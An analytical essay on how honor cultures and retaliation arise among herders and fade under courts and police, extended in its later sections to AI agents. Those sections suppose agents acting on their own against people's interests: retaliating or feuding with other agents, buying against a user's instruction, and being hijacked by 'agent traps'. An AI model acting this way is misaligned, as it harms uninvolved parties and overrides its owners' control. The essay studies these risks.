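| Memes | They copy norms that are good at spreading, whether or not the norms benefit them | Violence goes with honor norms but not with herding |
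| Evolved psychology | An inherited mechanism for protecting reputation becomes active where losing face means losing property | Violence appears among herders in general, soon after they take up herding, whatever their norms |
| Dual inheritance | Inherited dispositions combine with one or a few separate norms | A few norms go with both herding and violence |
| Niche construction | Inherited dispositions combine with many norms that reinforce each other | Many norms go with herding and violence, and losing one changes little |

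The standard example of dual inheritance is milk drinking. Adults who can digest fresh milk are most common in populations with a long tradition of drinking it, so a single custom has influenced the spread of a genetic trait. Niche construction takes its name from animals such as beavers, whose dams change the conditions in which later generations live. Linquist's human example is military training, where so many routines encourage obedience that dropping one would hardly make soldiers less obedient.

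He argues that Nisbett and Cohen's comparison cannot distinguish between these explanations. Southerners and northerners differed in their views on how people should respond to insults, respond to physical affronts and raise children. With only two populations, nobody can tell whether all three differences matter or only one does.

Linquist therefore used the Human Relations Area Files, an archive in which anthropologists have labeled every paragraph of thousands of pages of ethnography by subject. He took 8,441 excerpts on 18 subjects and, for each culture, calculated the share of excerpts that dealt with each subject. He writes that the excerpts cover 18 cultures, but his table lists 20: five of herders, eight of horticulturalists (small-scale farmers), and seven of intensive farmers.

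| Subject | Herders | Horticulturalists | Intensive farmers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarrels and insults within the group | 34.5% | 19.2% | 23.0% |
| Offenses against persons | 4.0% | 5.5% | 3.6% |
| Informal social control | 3.2% | 9.1% | 3.4% |
| Property offenses | 5.7% | 8.0% | 16.2% |

As Linquist predicted, quarrels took up a larger share of the writing about herders, and social control took up a larger share of the writing about horticulturalists. Both results are borderline significant, with p-values of 0.05 and 0.057. The groups did not differ significantly on offenses against persons, his other measure of aggression. He writes that herders had the highest average, but in his table the horticulturalists' average is higher. The shares also depend on what interested each anthropologist, which may not be what happened most often.

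Linquist treats social control, which includes gossip, ridicule and ostracism, as a sign that a culture condemns violence. The Garifuna, for example, mocked offenders in songs, while the Azande were careful not to offend neighbors who might be witches. The result for social control may therefore mean that horticulturalists relied more on cooperation-based reputations, which would fit Goldschmidt's point that farmers need their neighbors.

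Linquist rejects the meme explanation because it predicts no relationship between herding and quarrels, but quarrels were more common among herders. He considers evolved psychology unlikely because herding parents varied in their attitudes toward aggression in children. Excerpts from three of the five herding cultures described parents who encouraged or tolerated it, but Saami parents punished fighting. The Saami still quarreled a lot, so Linquist concludes that other parts of the culture made up for the missing norm, as niche construction predicts.

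That is a lot to conclude from the Saami, especially since the reports of strict parenting come from a single source. The same facts would fit the view that parents' norms have little effect, which is closer to evolved psychology. Moritz also counts the Saami as herders without an honor culture even though they quarrel often, so frequent quarrels are not enough to identify one. Linquist had too few excerpts about child-rearing for a statistical test, and he presents the work as a pilot study. Its better-supported contribution is the list of predictions, which others could test on communities that have recently begun or stopped herding.

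### Easy theft or absent law?

None of Linquist's four explanations depends on whether herders fight because animals are easy to steal or because no court will help them. He sorted cultures only by how they made a living, so his data can't separate these two causes. Property offenses took up a smaller share of the writing about herders than about either kind of farmer, which fits poorly with the theft explanation, although the difference was not significant. Herders' reputations may have deterred thieves, or the anthropologists may have labeled cattle raids as relations between communities rather than property offenses.

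The comparison of language groups comes closer to separating the effect of theft from the effect of weak law enforcement. Because the economists compare groups in the same country, differences between national governments and legal systems can't explain their results. They also account for population density, rugged terrain and night-time brightness, which partly reflect how remote an area is. But a country's police can be effective in one district and absent from another, and *Herding, Armed Conflict, and a Culture of Honor* acknowledges that no study of this kind can perfectly rule out differences in local institutions.

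The economists argue that weak local institutions are an unlikely explanation because they would have to increase retaliation without increasing first attacks. But this could happen, because victims have more reason to strike back where nobody arrests attackers, whether or not they own herds. The economists' measure records how much people depended on animals, not how often anyone stole them. The results are therefore evidence that herding matters even among people under the same national laws, but not that theft is the reason.

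A study by the criminologist Irshad Altheimer instead compared countries with different laws. According to Uskul and Cross, he found that the combination of scarce resources and weak law enforcement was associated with higher homicide rates in 51 nations between 2001 and 2005. This combination explained more of the variation in those rates than inequality, modernity, the ratio of men to women or ethnic diversity. Its importance fits the worked condition, in which neither easy theft nor weak authorities is enough alone. But scarcity is not the same as wealth that is easy to steal, and weak police could raise the homicide rate without any code of honor.

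The most useful evidence would come from comparing herders who face similar risks of theft under different governments. Moritz argues that honor cultures are likely among peasant herders but not among tribal ones. Anthropologists generally use "peasant" for rural people who live under a state, so if he is right, the herders with the least government do not have the strongest codes of honor. A state that taxes herders but doesn't protect them might encourage honor cultures more than having no state would.

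## Do honor cultures recede when courts and police become reliable?

If honor cultures arise where the law is weak, they should recede as the law becomes reliable. Broadstreet cites a study of 192 societies in which the psychologists Karen Ericksen and Heather Horton found a strong correlation between blood revenge and the absence of institutionalized justice. This correlation could arise because early enforcement prevents honor norms from forming, or because later enforcement dissolves norms that already exist. A government that wants to end feuds needs to know whether enforcement dissolves existing norms, but most of the evidence is about prevention.

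Nowak and colleagues' simulation doesn't separate the two either. Its 50 percent threshold comes from runs in which police effectiveness stayed constant, so policing never improved after an honor culture was established.

### Two customs under the same police

In the valley of 100 herders described earlier, thieves attempt 40 thefts per period and turn to soft herders when others become dangerous. Without authorities, retaliation is worthwhile once about 29 herders practice it. The table uses the same payoffs to show how this tipping point changes when police make up for a share of every loss.

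| Share of losses made good | Retaliators needed to make retaliation worthwhile | Herders who must stop together to end it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29 | 72 |
| Half | 65 | 36 |
| 80 percent | 86 | 15 |
| 90 percent | 93 | 8 |

A herder does better by retaliating if the share of herders who retaliate is above the tipping point. Otherwise, he does better by relying on the police. Retaliation therefore ends up either universal or absent, and both outcomes are equilibria.

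Suppose 40 of the 100 herders are newcomers who are already in the habit of retaliating. Without police, 40 is above the tipping point, so everyone else starts retaliating too. If there are already police who make up for half of all losses, the newcomers do better to stop retaliating. But if the same police arrive after all 100 herders have become retaliators, they all keep retaliating.

Even excellent police may not be enough to end retaliation. When 90 of 100 herders retaliate, the other ten suffer 31 of the 40 thefts, or 3.1 each. If the police make good 80 percent of losses, a herder who doesn't retaliate still loses 6.2 per period, while a retaliator loses only 2.2. If nobody retaliated, each herder would lose just 0.8 with the same police. All of them would gain if they stopped together, but thieves prefer to steal from the first few who rely on the police.

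Better police reduce the number of herders who must stop retaliating at the same time, which makes an agreement to stop more feasible. They can also reduce theft, and if attempted thefts fell to 10 per period, soft herders would be no more exposed to theft than retaliators. Retaliation would then not be worthwhile, no matter how many herders did it. In this example, catching thieves is a surer way to end revenge than compensating victims.

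A code may also outlast its usefulness because parents go on teaching it. Nisbett and Cohen used this idea to explain why honor survived in the South after herding declined. Linquist discusses it as cultural inertia and suggests measuring it by how long honor norms last among people they now disadvantage, such as herders who have taken up farming.

These two explanations of persistence predict different behavior from people who move. A man who retaliates only because his neighbors do should stop when he moves somewhere peaceful, but one who learned the code as a child may keep following it.

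### What the Scots-Irish brought with them

In *A History of Violence*, Grosjean (2014) studied the Scots-Irish, settlers who took honor norms to places with different institutions. She uses the term for Scots and Protestants from Ulster who came to America mostly before 1775. They settled in the North and the South and were at first violent in both. In New England and Virginia between 1676 and 1800, they made up less than 4 percent of the population but 18 percent of homicide assailants.

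Two centuries later, the influence of Scots-Irish settlers on homicide was visible only in the South. Grosjean compared homicide rates from 2000 to 2007 in 147 counties with settlers' places of origin recorded in the 1790 census. In the Deep South, which here means Virginia and the Carolinas, each additional percentage point of Scots-Irish settlers was associated with a 25 percent higher rate of homicide by white offenders. The figure was 18 percent when she compared counties within the same state. German settlers had come at about the same time for similar reasons, but their settlement showed no such association. Scots-Irish settlement also didn't predict robbery in the Deep South, so its effect there did not extend to crime in general.

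To test whether institutions explain the regional difference, she used the age of each county's government and the number of newspapers per person in 1840. Counties hired the sheriffs and ran the jails, and newspapers helped hold officials accountable. In a county that was average on both measures, an additional percentage point of Scots-Irish settlers was associated with 15 percent more homicide by white offenders. In a hypothetical county as new as the newest and with the fewest newspapers, the figure was 80 percent. At the opposite extreme, more Scots-Irish settlers were associated with less homicide by white offenders.

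Weak institutions alone did not predict homicide. This fits poorly with models in which weak law is enough to produce an honor culture, but it is consistent with models in which retaliation spreads only if enough people already practice it.

The size of the effect is harder to explain. Scots-Irish settlers made up about 3 percent of the Deep South's population in 1790, or 7 percent of its white population. If those shares have not changed and the settlers' descendants account for the whole effect, they would have to kill at more than ten times the rate of other white people, but the original settlers killed at only about five times the rate of other colonists. So either their neighbors adopted the honor code, as Grosjean suggests, or the settlement figures partly reflect something else about these counties.

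Grosjean's data also contain some evidence that the honor culture was receding. From 1980 to 2007, the relationship between Scots-Irish settlement and homicide in the South weakened by about 3.4 percent a year, which would halve it every 20 years. It can't have weakened at that rate since 1790, because it would have had to start hundreds of times stronger than it was in 1980. The decline must have started late or sped up, which is consistent with her view that southern institutions took most of two centuries to catch up with northern ones.

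Attitudes changed too. In the Deep South, people of Scots-Irish ancestry were more likely to keep a gun at home and had less confidence in the federal government and the Supreme Court. On average, these differences were more than four times as large among people born before 1953 as among those born later. It looks as if parents have been passing on the honor code less and less faithfully. For homicide, though, the link to a county's 1790 population could have weakened partly because of migration. As people move in and out, the 1790 population becomes a poorer predictor of who lives there today, even if nobody has changed their mind about honor.

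Some parts of an honor culture fade faster than this. The southern duel disappeared within about a decade. Dueling needs public acceptance, but a man can teach his son to hit back without anyone's approval.

### Mines that came before sheriffs

In *The Wild West Is Wild*, Couttenier, Grosjean and Sangnier (2017) studied American mineral discoveries, where chance more or less determined whether valuable property appeared before or after the law did. Prospectors found some deposits before the land belonged to an organized county in a state or colony, and others afterward. Of the 3,108 present-day counties in the study, 849 have had mineral discoveries, and 217 had at least one before formal institutions arrived.

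In nineteenth-century data, a new mineral discovery nearly doubled the homicide rate in counties where minerals had also been discovered before the law arrived, but had no clear effect in other counties. However, only 5 of the 63 counties had early discoveries, and the main estimate is only marginally significant. Homicide records begin after a county was organized, so the study can't show how violent the mining camps were while they had no law.

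The modern data cover far more counties. In 2000, counties with more early discoveries still had more murders and assaults, while later discoveries made no difference. The result held when Couttenier and colleagues compared only counties with minerals. It also held when they counted only discoveries made within ten years before or after a county's organization, so older mines alone don't explain it. The effect is modest. A one-standard-deviation increase in early discoveries was associated with a rise in violent crime of 4 percent of a standard deviation, about as much as a similar change in education or income.

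Early mineral discoveries had hardly any effect on property crime. *The Wild West is Wild* (Couttenier, Grosjean and Sangnier 2013), an earlier draft, takes this as a sign that miners developed a private system of property rights. Deterrence could produce the same pattern, since people who defend their claims by force may keep their property fairly safe and still get hurt.

Formal institutions had existed in all of these counties for roughly a century by 2000, so any decline in the honor culture has been slow or incomplete. However, the draft also attributes part of the persistence to poor courts in later years, which would mean that the original cause of the violence had not entirely disappeared. The published version argues that norms and institutions shape each other so closely that researchers can't measure their effects separately.

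Bérard, summarizing the research in *Once upon a time in the Wild West*, limits the finding to institutions that are in place before violence becomes the dominant culture. The study shows that such institutions reduce violence, but it doesn't show that institutions introduced later can do so.

### Mountie forts and hockey penalties

*The Mounties, Hockey Violence, and the Origins of Peace in the Canadian Prairies* (2015) describes research by the economist Pascual Restrepo, who used prairie settlers' distance from early forts of the Mounties, Canada's mounted police, to measure how much protection they had. In *Canada's History of Violence* (The New York Times, 2015), Restrepo reports that communities at least 62 miles from a former fort had 45 percent more homicides per person in 2014 than closer ones, and 55 percent more violent crime. The difference remained after he accounted for population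 and urbanization.

No homicide statistics survive from the settlement period, so Restrepo looked at the 1911 census. Places far from the forts had more widows than widowers, which suggests that many men had died. He considers homicide the most likely cause, but farm and railway accidents also killed men, and widowers may have remarried sooner than widows or moved away.

He then studied people who had left home. Among 737 National Hockey League players born on the prairies, those from places beyond the Mounties' reach received about 1.4 penalty minutes per game between 1980 and 2007, compared with about 1 for the others, a difference of roughly one two-minute penalty every five games. The difference held among players on the same team and in the same position.

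These hockey players all had the same referees, so what their hometown neighbors would have done can't alone explain why they broke the rules. This supports the view that people learn a code when they are young and keep it when they move. Restrepo adds that players' backgrounds often mattered less as they gained experience in the league. But referees penalize clumsiness as well as aggression, and a rougher style of youth hockey in remote towns could explain the difference without any code of honor.

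Restrepo also found that early Mountie control crowded out violent cultures that immigrants had brought with them. Like the fading of Scots-Irish violence in the North, this is evidence that institutions already in place can lead newcomers to abandon an honor code. A code that a whole community shares is harder to end, as the example of the 40 newcomers in the valley illustrates.

### When honor keeps people out of court

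In the frontier studies, violent people may have kept the law away, rather than the law's absence making people violent. Couttenier and colleagues found that mineral deposits explain less than 1 percent of the variation in when counties were organized, while geography explains about half, so prospectors seem to have had little influence on when the law arrived. Grosjean likewise found that the Scots-Irish share of a county's settlers was unrelated to her measures of institutions. But she had no source of random variation in institutions and cautions that she can't fully rule out reverse causation. Restrepo's comparison has a similar weakness if the Mounties built their forts in places that were already easier to govern.

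An honor code can also weaken courts once they are established. In the herding example, retaliation stops being worthwhile when the expected harm to the herder exceeds about 33. Suppose the fight does him 20 in harm and a prison sentence would do another 30. If courts convict half of all avengers, his expected harm is 35, so he does not retaliate. If jurors who share the code convict only one in ten, his expected harm is 23, so he retaliates. Couttenier and colleagues did not measure verdicts, but they suggest that such lenient juries may have helped keep violence high in mining counties.

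People may also avoid good courts because they think the courts are bad. In the herding example, retaliation stops once authorities compensate victims for about 40 percent of losses. If the true figure is 60 percent but victims believe it is 20 percent, they retaliate instead of going to court, so they never discover their mistake.

In rural Pakistan, Acemoglu, Cheema and colleagues tested whether information can correct such beliefs by truthfully telling people that state courts had reduced their delays (*Trust in State and Nonstate Actors*, 2020). People who heard this said they were more likely to use the courts and allocated more money to the state in high-stakes games. The news also had negative effects on nonstate actors, the alternatives people use to settle disputes. In their working paper (*Trust in State and Non-State Actors*, 2018), the researchers explain this as motivated reasoning,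 in which people who rely less on nonstate institutions become less likely to think well of them. They conclude that the cycle in which an ineffective state makes its rivals more legitimate may be reversible.

This is encouraging evidence that honor cultures can recede, because distrust of the state was already substantial. But the experiment measured intentions and choices in games, not acts of revenge. A person who hears an announcement about court delays learns only that the courts have improved. In an honor culture, he would also need to know whether his neighbors will think less of him for using them.

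### Strong states that people distrust

A state can be strong without protecting everyone reliably. The Mounties protected settlers, but they also enforced a pass system that restricted the movement of First Nations people. According to *Northwest Mounted Police*, the Mounties knew the system had no basis in law and violated a treaty with the Blackfoot. In 1893 their commissioner ordered them to stop enforcing it, but the Department of Indian Affairs overruled him. Distance from a fort therefore measures protection for only part of the population, because a fort that provided third-party enforcement for settlers could also illegally restrict the movement of Blackfoot people nearby.

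If police in the valley recovered 80 percent of one group's losses and none of another's, the second group would have much the same incentives as it had without police. An official figure for police effectiveness would not show this, because it averages over people whom the state treats very differently.

In Albania, repression alone held back blood feuds only while the state was strong. The northern highlanders have a customary code, the Kanun, which regulates these feuds. Global Initiative's *Blood feuds in Albania exploited by criminal groups* describes the feud as a way of protecting families where there was no strong central state. The communist regime put an end to customary law, but *Blood feuds in contemporary Albania* recounts that the traditional mentality persisted. Old feuds resumed in the 1990s, when there was a vacuum of state power.

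Kasneci, in *Blood-Feuds, Legal Pluralism, and State Authority in Albania*, compares five periods of Albanian rule and argues that the state has only ever tried repression. In her view, repression doesn't displace the logic of the Kanun, so the code persists when the state's capacity weakens. The models allow for this, because a dictatorship that imprisons avengers can deter killings without changing the expectations that sustained them. Families may still expect one another to retaliate as soon as they safely can.

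*Feud, Law, and Society in Mid-Nineteenth-Century Northern Albania* (2023) examines how customary and Ottoman law interacted in the town of Dibra before Albanian independence. The Ottoman government looked for ways to eliminate feuds, but the Kanun, the highlanders' customary law, also contributed to the Tanzimat, the empire's program of legal reform. Working with custom could in principle let someone be the first to rely on the courts without looking weak, because his neighbors would recognize the settlement as honorable. However, it did not end feuding in the region.

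Some historians would reverse the causal story and treat feuds as partly a cause of weak states. *Blood Feuds in Serbia, Montenegro, and Albania Over the Past Two Centuries* argues that tribal life in northern Albania prevented any government from replacing custom with law.

The decline of Albanian feuds is hard to measure because people have had reasons to invent them. A foreign government may grant asylum to someone in danger from a feud. The Home Office's *Country policy and information note* (2024), which guides British asylum decisions, reports that organizations have issued false letters attesting to feuds. Criminal groups also exploit the custom, which makes it harder to tell a feud killing from an ordinary gang murder.

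Even so, the Home Office concludes that feuds have become rarer. A British tribunal found in 2012 that they were few and declining, and later evidence indicates that the decline has continued. Only a very small minority of Albanians, mostly in the north, now have any link to a feud. This decline is consistent with dissolution, but better courts may not be the only cause, because emigration from the northern highlands would also leave fewer families to carry on a feud.

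## Would AI agents face the conditions that favor honor in the models?

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions over many steps, such as buying, posting or running code. When it deals with strangers online, its owner may be as unable to rely on courts as a herder in the mountains. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond and colleagues, 2025) raises the possibility that competition could select for vengefulness in AI systems, as it plausibly did in humans. Hammond and colleagues don't model this, and the models of honor describe people and animals, so applying those models to AI agents is an inference that depends on how many of their conditions hold online.

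### Property that strangers can take

An agent may control a budget, payment credentials, computing time and private information. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) warn of "agent traps", websites or messages that hijack an agent and could make it send money or sign a contract. Hammond and colleagues add the risk of extortion, for instance by hacking a system to limit its resources. A thief can quickly move money out of an agent's account, much as he could drive off a herder's cattle but not a farmer's land. But a thief who copies private information, such as a customer list, leaves the original behind. Retaliation can't make him forget what he copied, so it could only deter future thieves.

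Some of the harm agents could do is spread too thinly for anyone to avenge. Hammond and colleagues imagine an assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can decide later. Each restaurant loses a little, and in the herding example small losses don't justify retaliation.

An AI agent's losses fall on its owner. Unlike a herder, who may starve without animals, the agent has no wealth of its own to protect. It can acquire an incentive to retaliate only through people, if developers train it to guard its owner's interests or if owners keep the agents that lose them the least.

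### Who pays when an agent goes wrong?

According to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026), US law doesn't hold an agent itself responsible when something goes wrong, so the victim has to find a person or company to blame. That can be difficult even in a small case. In Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026), Aashis Luitel imagines a user who tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it, and the agent buys it anyway. The retailer has a record of the order from the user's account, the agent's provider has the instruction not to buy, and the payment service has the charge. All three records may be accurate, but nothing in them links the charge to the task.

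The AI AGENT Act, a Senate bill from July 2026, would generally require agents acting for users to keep real-time records. It would also direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to find or develop standards for verifying a user's permission. Luitel objects that the bill wouldn't expressly require evidence connecting different companies' records. Banks have the same problem. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) notes that a bank may see what an agent spent without seeing what the shopper authorized.

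Card networks have gone further than legislators. Chargeflow, which sells help with payment disputes, reports in *AI Agent Chargeback Liability* that Visa's October 2026 rules make the cardholder responsible for the actions of a registered agent provider. But Visa set no separate dispute procedure for agents, so the ordinary rules for online card purchases apply. The merchant pays unless it wins the dispute or the network's authentication shifts liability for fraud to the card's issuer. No rule makes the agent platform liable. American Express has promised to cover erroneous purchases by registered agents, according to a press release in The Green Sheet, which warns that companies are building systems for agent payments much faster than systems for handling disputes over them. In Britain, the Treasury closed a consultation on agent payments on October 6, and Chargeflow found no response as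 of November 16.

So recourse is weak for only some agent transactions. A shopper with a credit card has someone to complain to, but an owner whose agent was tricked by an anonymous agent may have nobody. In the herding example, retaliation stopped being worthwhile once authorities compensated victims for about 40 percent of losses. There seems to be no published figure for the share of losses that agents' owners recover, and it probably varies a great deal with how they pay.

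### Who remembers what an agent did?

An agent can build a reputation only if others recognize it when they meet it again. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of 30 agents, found that only 7 published stable identifiers and address ranges that websites could check. For 21, it found no documentation that they disclosed by default that they were AI. Only one, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, signed its requests cryptographically so that websites could confirm where they came from.

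Other companies have been building similar systems. Visa's protocol uses agent-specific signatures to help merchants recognize trusted agents, and Mastercard issues payment tokens that tie an agent to an individual user. Public standards are at an earlier stage. NIST (2026) asked for comments by April 2 on a concept paper about agents' identity and authorization. It received more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, and plans a demonstration project.

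A signature identifies whoever holds the key, which may not be enough to support a reputation. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) points out that an ordinary scripted program can use an agent's authenticated identity. Luitel notes that a retailer may recognize an agent's provider without knowing which agent it is dealing with. The provider as a whole could then gain a reputation for retaliation, even if its agents behave differently from one another.

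Designers of these systems also mostly want to record good behavior. Tomašev and colleagues propose digital credentials that an agent could carry between marketplaces to prove, for example, that it had completed transactions successfully. This is a cooperation-based reputation, which supports shunning. A punishment-based reputation would need a record of how the agent responded when someone cheated it. Such a record might also help attackers choose targets. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, warn that attackers could use leaked activity logs to identify valuable targets. In the models, attackers could use a public list of agents that had never retaliated in the same way.

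Repeated dealings may be the condition that agents meet most easily. Tomašev and colleagues expect that assistants could negotiate with each other far more often than people can. If the next deal is only a second away, it is worth almost as much as the current one, which means a discount factor close to 1. A higher discount factor makes any reputation more valuable, but in Fouka and Schläpfer's formulas it raised cooperation much more under a cooperation-based reputation than under a punishment-based one. Fast, frequent trade therefore favors shunning over revenge, if agents keep the same names.

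### Does the market copy the vengeful?

According to Hammond and colleagues, selection acts on AI systems in at least two ways. Training adjusts a model toward whatever its objective rewards. Developers, users and regulators then decide which models to copy, replace or ban. Both can work much faster than imitating a successful neighbor.

Hammond and colleagues think conflict-prone traits are most likely to spread when developers select systems for their performance relative to others, since one agent's loss is then another's gain. But such selection rewards spite as much as honor, because an agent that harmed its rivals without provocation would also score well. The herder, by contrast, retaliates to protect what he has. Selection would favor honor in particular only if it favored agents that were attacked less because others knew they would retaliate.

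AI models may also pick up vengefulness without competition, because they learn from text by people who have it. Hammond and colleagues grant that a willingness to punish cheats is often critical to cooperation, but they call vengefulness a crude instrument and would prefer carefully calibrated punishment.

### Names that are cheap to drop

A herder who lets a theft pass is stuck with the reputation it gives him among his neighbors, but an agent's owner may be able to leave a bad reputation behind by opening a new account. Tomašev and colleagues describe one type of identifier for disposable agents with temporary tasks and another for valuable agents that need a lasting identity. Chan and colleagues cite a person who defrauded Spotify of millions of dollars by generating music and streaming it through fake accounts.

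The assumption that a single lapse does permanent damage may not hold for agents that can easily change their names. Suppose the herder could take a new name after every theft, and strangers presumed that anyone with a new name was tough. He would suffer no more attacks than a known retaliator, so he would retaliate only if he lost less by it than by changing his name. He lost 20 by retaliating in the example, while an AI agent may lose almost nothing by opening a new account.

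Taking a new name after giving in can't last as a strategy if every agent does it. New names would then belong mostly to agents that had given in, so attackers would expect any newcomer to give in too. An agent would have to earn a reputation by fighting, and would have good reason to keep its name afterward.

Easily replaced names may also weaken shunning more than revenge. Shunning works only if others recognize the cheat later, and a cheat with a bad name has reason to change it. An avenger has reason to keep his name, and his revenge works if others recognize him and he can reach the attacker once. A marketplace with disposable accounts could therefore push agents toward retaliation, even though frequent trade pushes them the other way. The marketplace could limit this effect by making new accounts expensive or by trusting newcomers very little.

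### Copies, backups and easy exit

Many agents may run on a small number of underlying models, according to Hammond and colleagues. If others judge all copies of a model by what one of them does, each act of retaliation protects more than one agent. An agent that expects only a few more dealings might have a discount factor of 0.2. With the herder's other numbers, future safety is worth 1.25 to this agent, and it loses 20 by retaliating. But if 17 such agents share a reputation that any one of them could ruin, the safety at stake is worth 21.25, and retaliating is worthwhile. A shared reputation can therefore make up for each agent's short life, as it can in a family whose name outlasts its members.

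This requires the copies to behave alike. Chan and colleagues note that two instances of the same model can have different users and act differently, so others may learn little about one instance from how the other behaves.

An owner who can restore a damaged agent from a backup has less to fear from a fight, which lowers C, the cost of retaliating, and makes retaliation more attractive. But the attacker may have a backup too. In Berger and De Silva's model, deterrence failed when fights did attackers little harm, so owners with good backups might retaliate more often but deter less. Backups would also keep agents from proving anything by dueling, because Allen and Reed's theory requires a real risk of death, and an agent doesn't face one if its owner can restore it in a minute.

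A victim that can leave a marketplace has an alternative that most herders lack. With the herder's numbers, retaliating would be better than staying soft and moving to a safer marketplace only if the fees and remaining losses there exceeded about 5.2 per period. Exit also weakens the threat of shunning, because a cheat can leave as easily as a victim.

### Contracts that enforce themselves

With escrow, a third party holds the payment until both sides have done what they promised, so there is less for a cheat to take. In the models, this lowers L, the loss per attack. A smart contract, a program that automatically carries out an agreement on a shared digital ledger, can do the same without a trusted intermediary. Chan and colleagues point out that its main limit is that it needs a reliable digital source for the facts. It can release a payment when a file arrives, but it can't check a building's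 condition.

Some mistakes can also be reversed. Banks roll back fraudulent transactions, and Chan and colleagues propose extending this to more of what agents do. Where a rollback works, it restores what the owner lost and raises q, the share of the loss that authorities make good. But it may make owners careless, and it can't undo physical harm.

The same technology could make threats more believable, as anger does for people in Frank's theory. Hammond and colleagues note that an AI agent could serve as a commitment device, and that some commitments are believable only if no human can intervene. If others can inspect the agent's code, it might deter them before it has fought anyone, without needing a temper or a reputation. But it could also carry out its threat by mistake. Hammond and colleagues cite an automated American missile defense system that shot down a British plane in 2003, killing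 both people aboard. The operators had a minute to override the system but trusted it.

### Owners and developers

Every agent has a deployer, and a victim who can identify the deployer may be able to sue. Chan and colleagues propose tying agents to people or companies much as license plates tie cars to drivers, perhaps through an intermediary that reveals the name only when necessary. This would raise q, because victims could recover losses, and would probably reduce attacks. It would also make retaliation riskier, since the avenger's owner could be identified too. Hammond and colleagues argue that an agent could become known for carrying out threats even at a loss to itself, but that this would help only if it could escape later punishment for doing so. They doubt that will be possible in many cases.

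Finding an agent's owner doesn't settle who is at fault. Tomašev and colleagues list seven possible causes of an agent's bad behavior, including a flawed model, a malicious user and a hack by another agent. They recommend legal rules that could treat a coordinated group of agents as a single accountable entity, much like a corporation. They also propose automated overseers that would freeze suspicious accounts and pass only the hardest cases on to people. These forms of third-party enforcement are still proposals.

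The biggest difference from a human community is that developers can choose what their agents are like. Hammond and colleagues suggest reducing vengefulness by changing the training process or the human-written data. In the valley without police, 72 of the 100 herders had to give up revenge together. A company that supplied 72 of the valley's 100 agents could make that change with one update. It could also start the custom of revenge by supplying enough retaliators to pass the tipping point.

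Developers can choose how their agents behave, but selection still operates, because a developer who makes peaceful agents may lose customers if vengeful ones get better results for their owners. The decision now rests with a few companies, which regulators and courts can reach more easily than individual herders in remote mountains.

### Hacking back

The nearest human case is the dispute over "hacking back", in which the victim of a cyberattack breaks into the attacker's computers. Cooley's *New Federal Program Deputizes Private Companies to ‘Hack Back’* (2026) explains that US companies have had to defend themselves while the law barred them from hacking back. According to Lawfare, employees of a company that hacked back could go to federal prison. Many of the attackers are abroad, so these companies resemble a herder whose government punishes revenge but catches few thieves.

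Some politicians want to let victims of cyberattacks or their agents fight back. A bill that Senator Mike Lee introduced in July 2026 would revive letters of marque, the licenses that once allowed private ships to raid an enemy. His office's *Lee Bill Authorizes American Hackers to Fight Foreign Cyberattacks* (2026) presents deterrence as one of the bill's aims.

The following month, President Trump signed a more limited measure, the White House's *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026). It creates a program that lets vetted companies spy on or disrupt foreign criminal groups' computers. Officials must approve every operation in writing, and the departments in charge may require a bond of at least $1 million. A company that exceeds its approved limits, for example by hitting an American's computer, must stop and report it.

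This is closer to deputized law enforcement than to an honor culture, because the companies act for the government and a victim doesn't become known for retaliating on its own behalf. Spying operations are also meant to stay secret, and they can't build a reputation for revenge if no one hears about them.

Even with this supervision, a company could hit the wrong party. Attackers often hide behind innocent systems, as a reader commented on a security expert's blog post, *Is “Hackback” Official US Cybersecurity Strategy?* (Schneier, 2026). Cooley warns that a hosting company between the two sides may not notice an operation until something breaks. Participants could also face prosecution under foreign law and retaliation from their targets. Bloomberg Government's *New Trump Cyber Strategy Prompts Companies to Mull Legal Limits* reports concerns that hacking back in general could disrupt investigations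 and harm innocent people.

The memorandum also creates a risk by instructing officials to assume that a foreign group is independent of its government unless clear intelligence shows otherwise. If that assumption is wrong, an operation against supposed criminals could hit a foreign state. Coker (2026), in *Trump Authorizes Private Sector Participation in Offensive Cyber Operations*, reports warnings about both attribution and escalation.

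Berger and De Silva's example suggests that the risk of hitting the wrong party might not stop retaliation. In it, a thief breaks even against an owner who fights back 40 percent of the time. A thief would also break even against a victim who always strikes back but identifies the right attacker only 40 percent of the time. If that rate rose to 45 percent, retaliation would deter a well-informed thief, but a victim who was attacked anyway would still be more likely than not to strike an uninvolved party.

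An innocent party with a reputation to protect would then have its own reason to retaliate, as the Brunis did over the ram. A malicious agent could start such a feud deliberately by routing an attack through a rival's computer. The two families had a season between blows to discover the mistake, but two automated agents could retaliate against each other a hundred times before either owner checked on them.

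## Do AI agents retaliate or build reputations for retaliation?

An automated feud like that can start only if AI agents retaliate. Most of the evidence comes from games that language models play for points. Many of these agents stop cooperating with a player who cheats them, and some give up points to punish. No published study seems to test whether they retaliate more often when it would earn them a reputation.

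### Three reasons to strike back

An agent that strikes back may simply be reciprocating, treating others as they treated it, usually by withdrawing cooperation. It may be taking revenge, giving up something of its own to harm whoever wronged it. Or it may be taking revenge because others are watching and will treat it differently afterward.

Revenge is honor-like only when it is meant for an audience. In the models of honor, a herder chases a thief because his neighbors will hear of it. A herder who would give chase even if nobody would ever hear of it wants revenge for its own sake, and one who stops trading with the thief is reciprocating.

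To detect honor-like revenge, researchers would have to keep the offense and the payoff an agent gives up to punish it the same, and vary only whether future opponents learn of the response. They could then add an authority that compensates victims. If the models apply to AI agents, the agents should take revenge more often when future opponents will learn of it, and this difference should shrink as the authority becomes more effective.

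### Agents that stop cooperating

In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 played a ten-round prisoner's dilemma against a program that defected once and then always cooperated. GPT-4 never cooperated again after that defection. The result held when the researchers relabeled the options, changed their order, or replaced points with dollars or coins.

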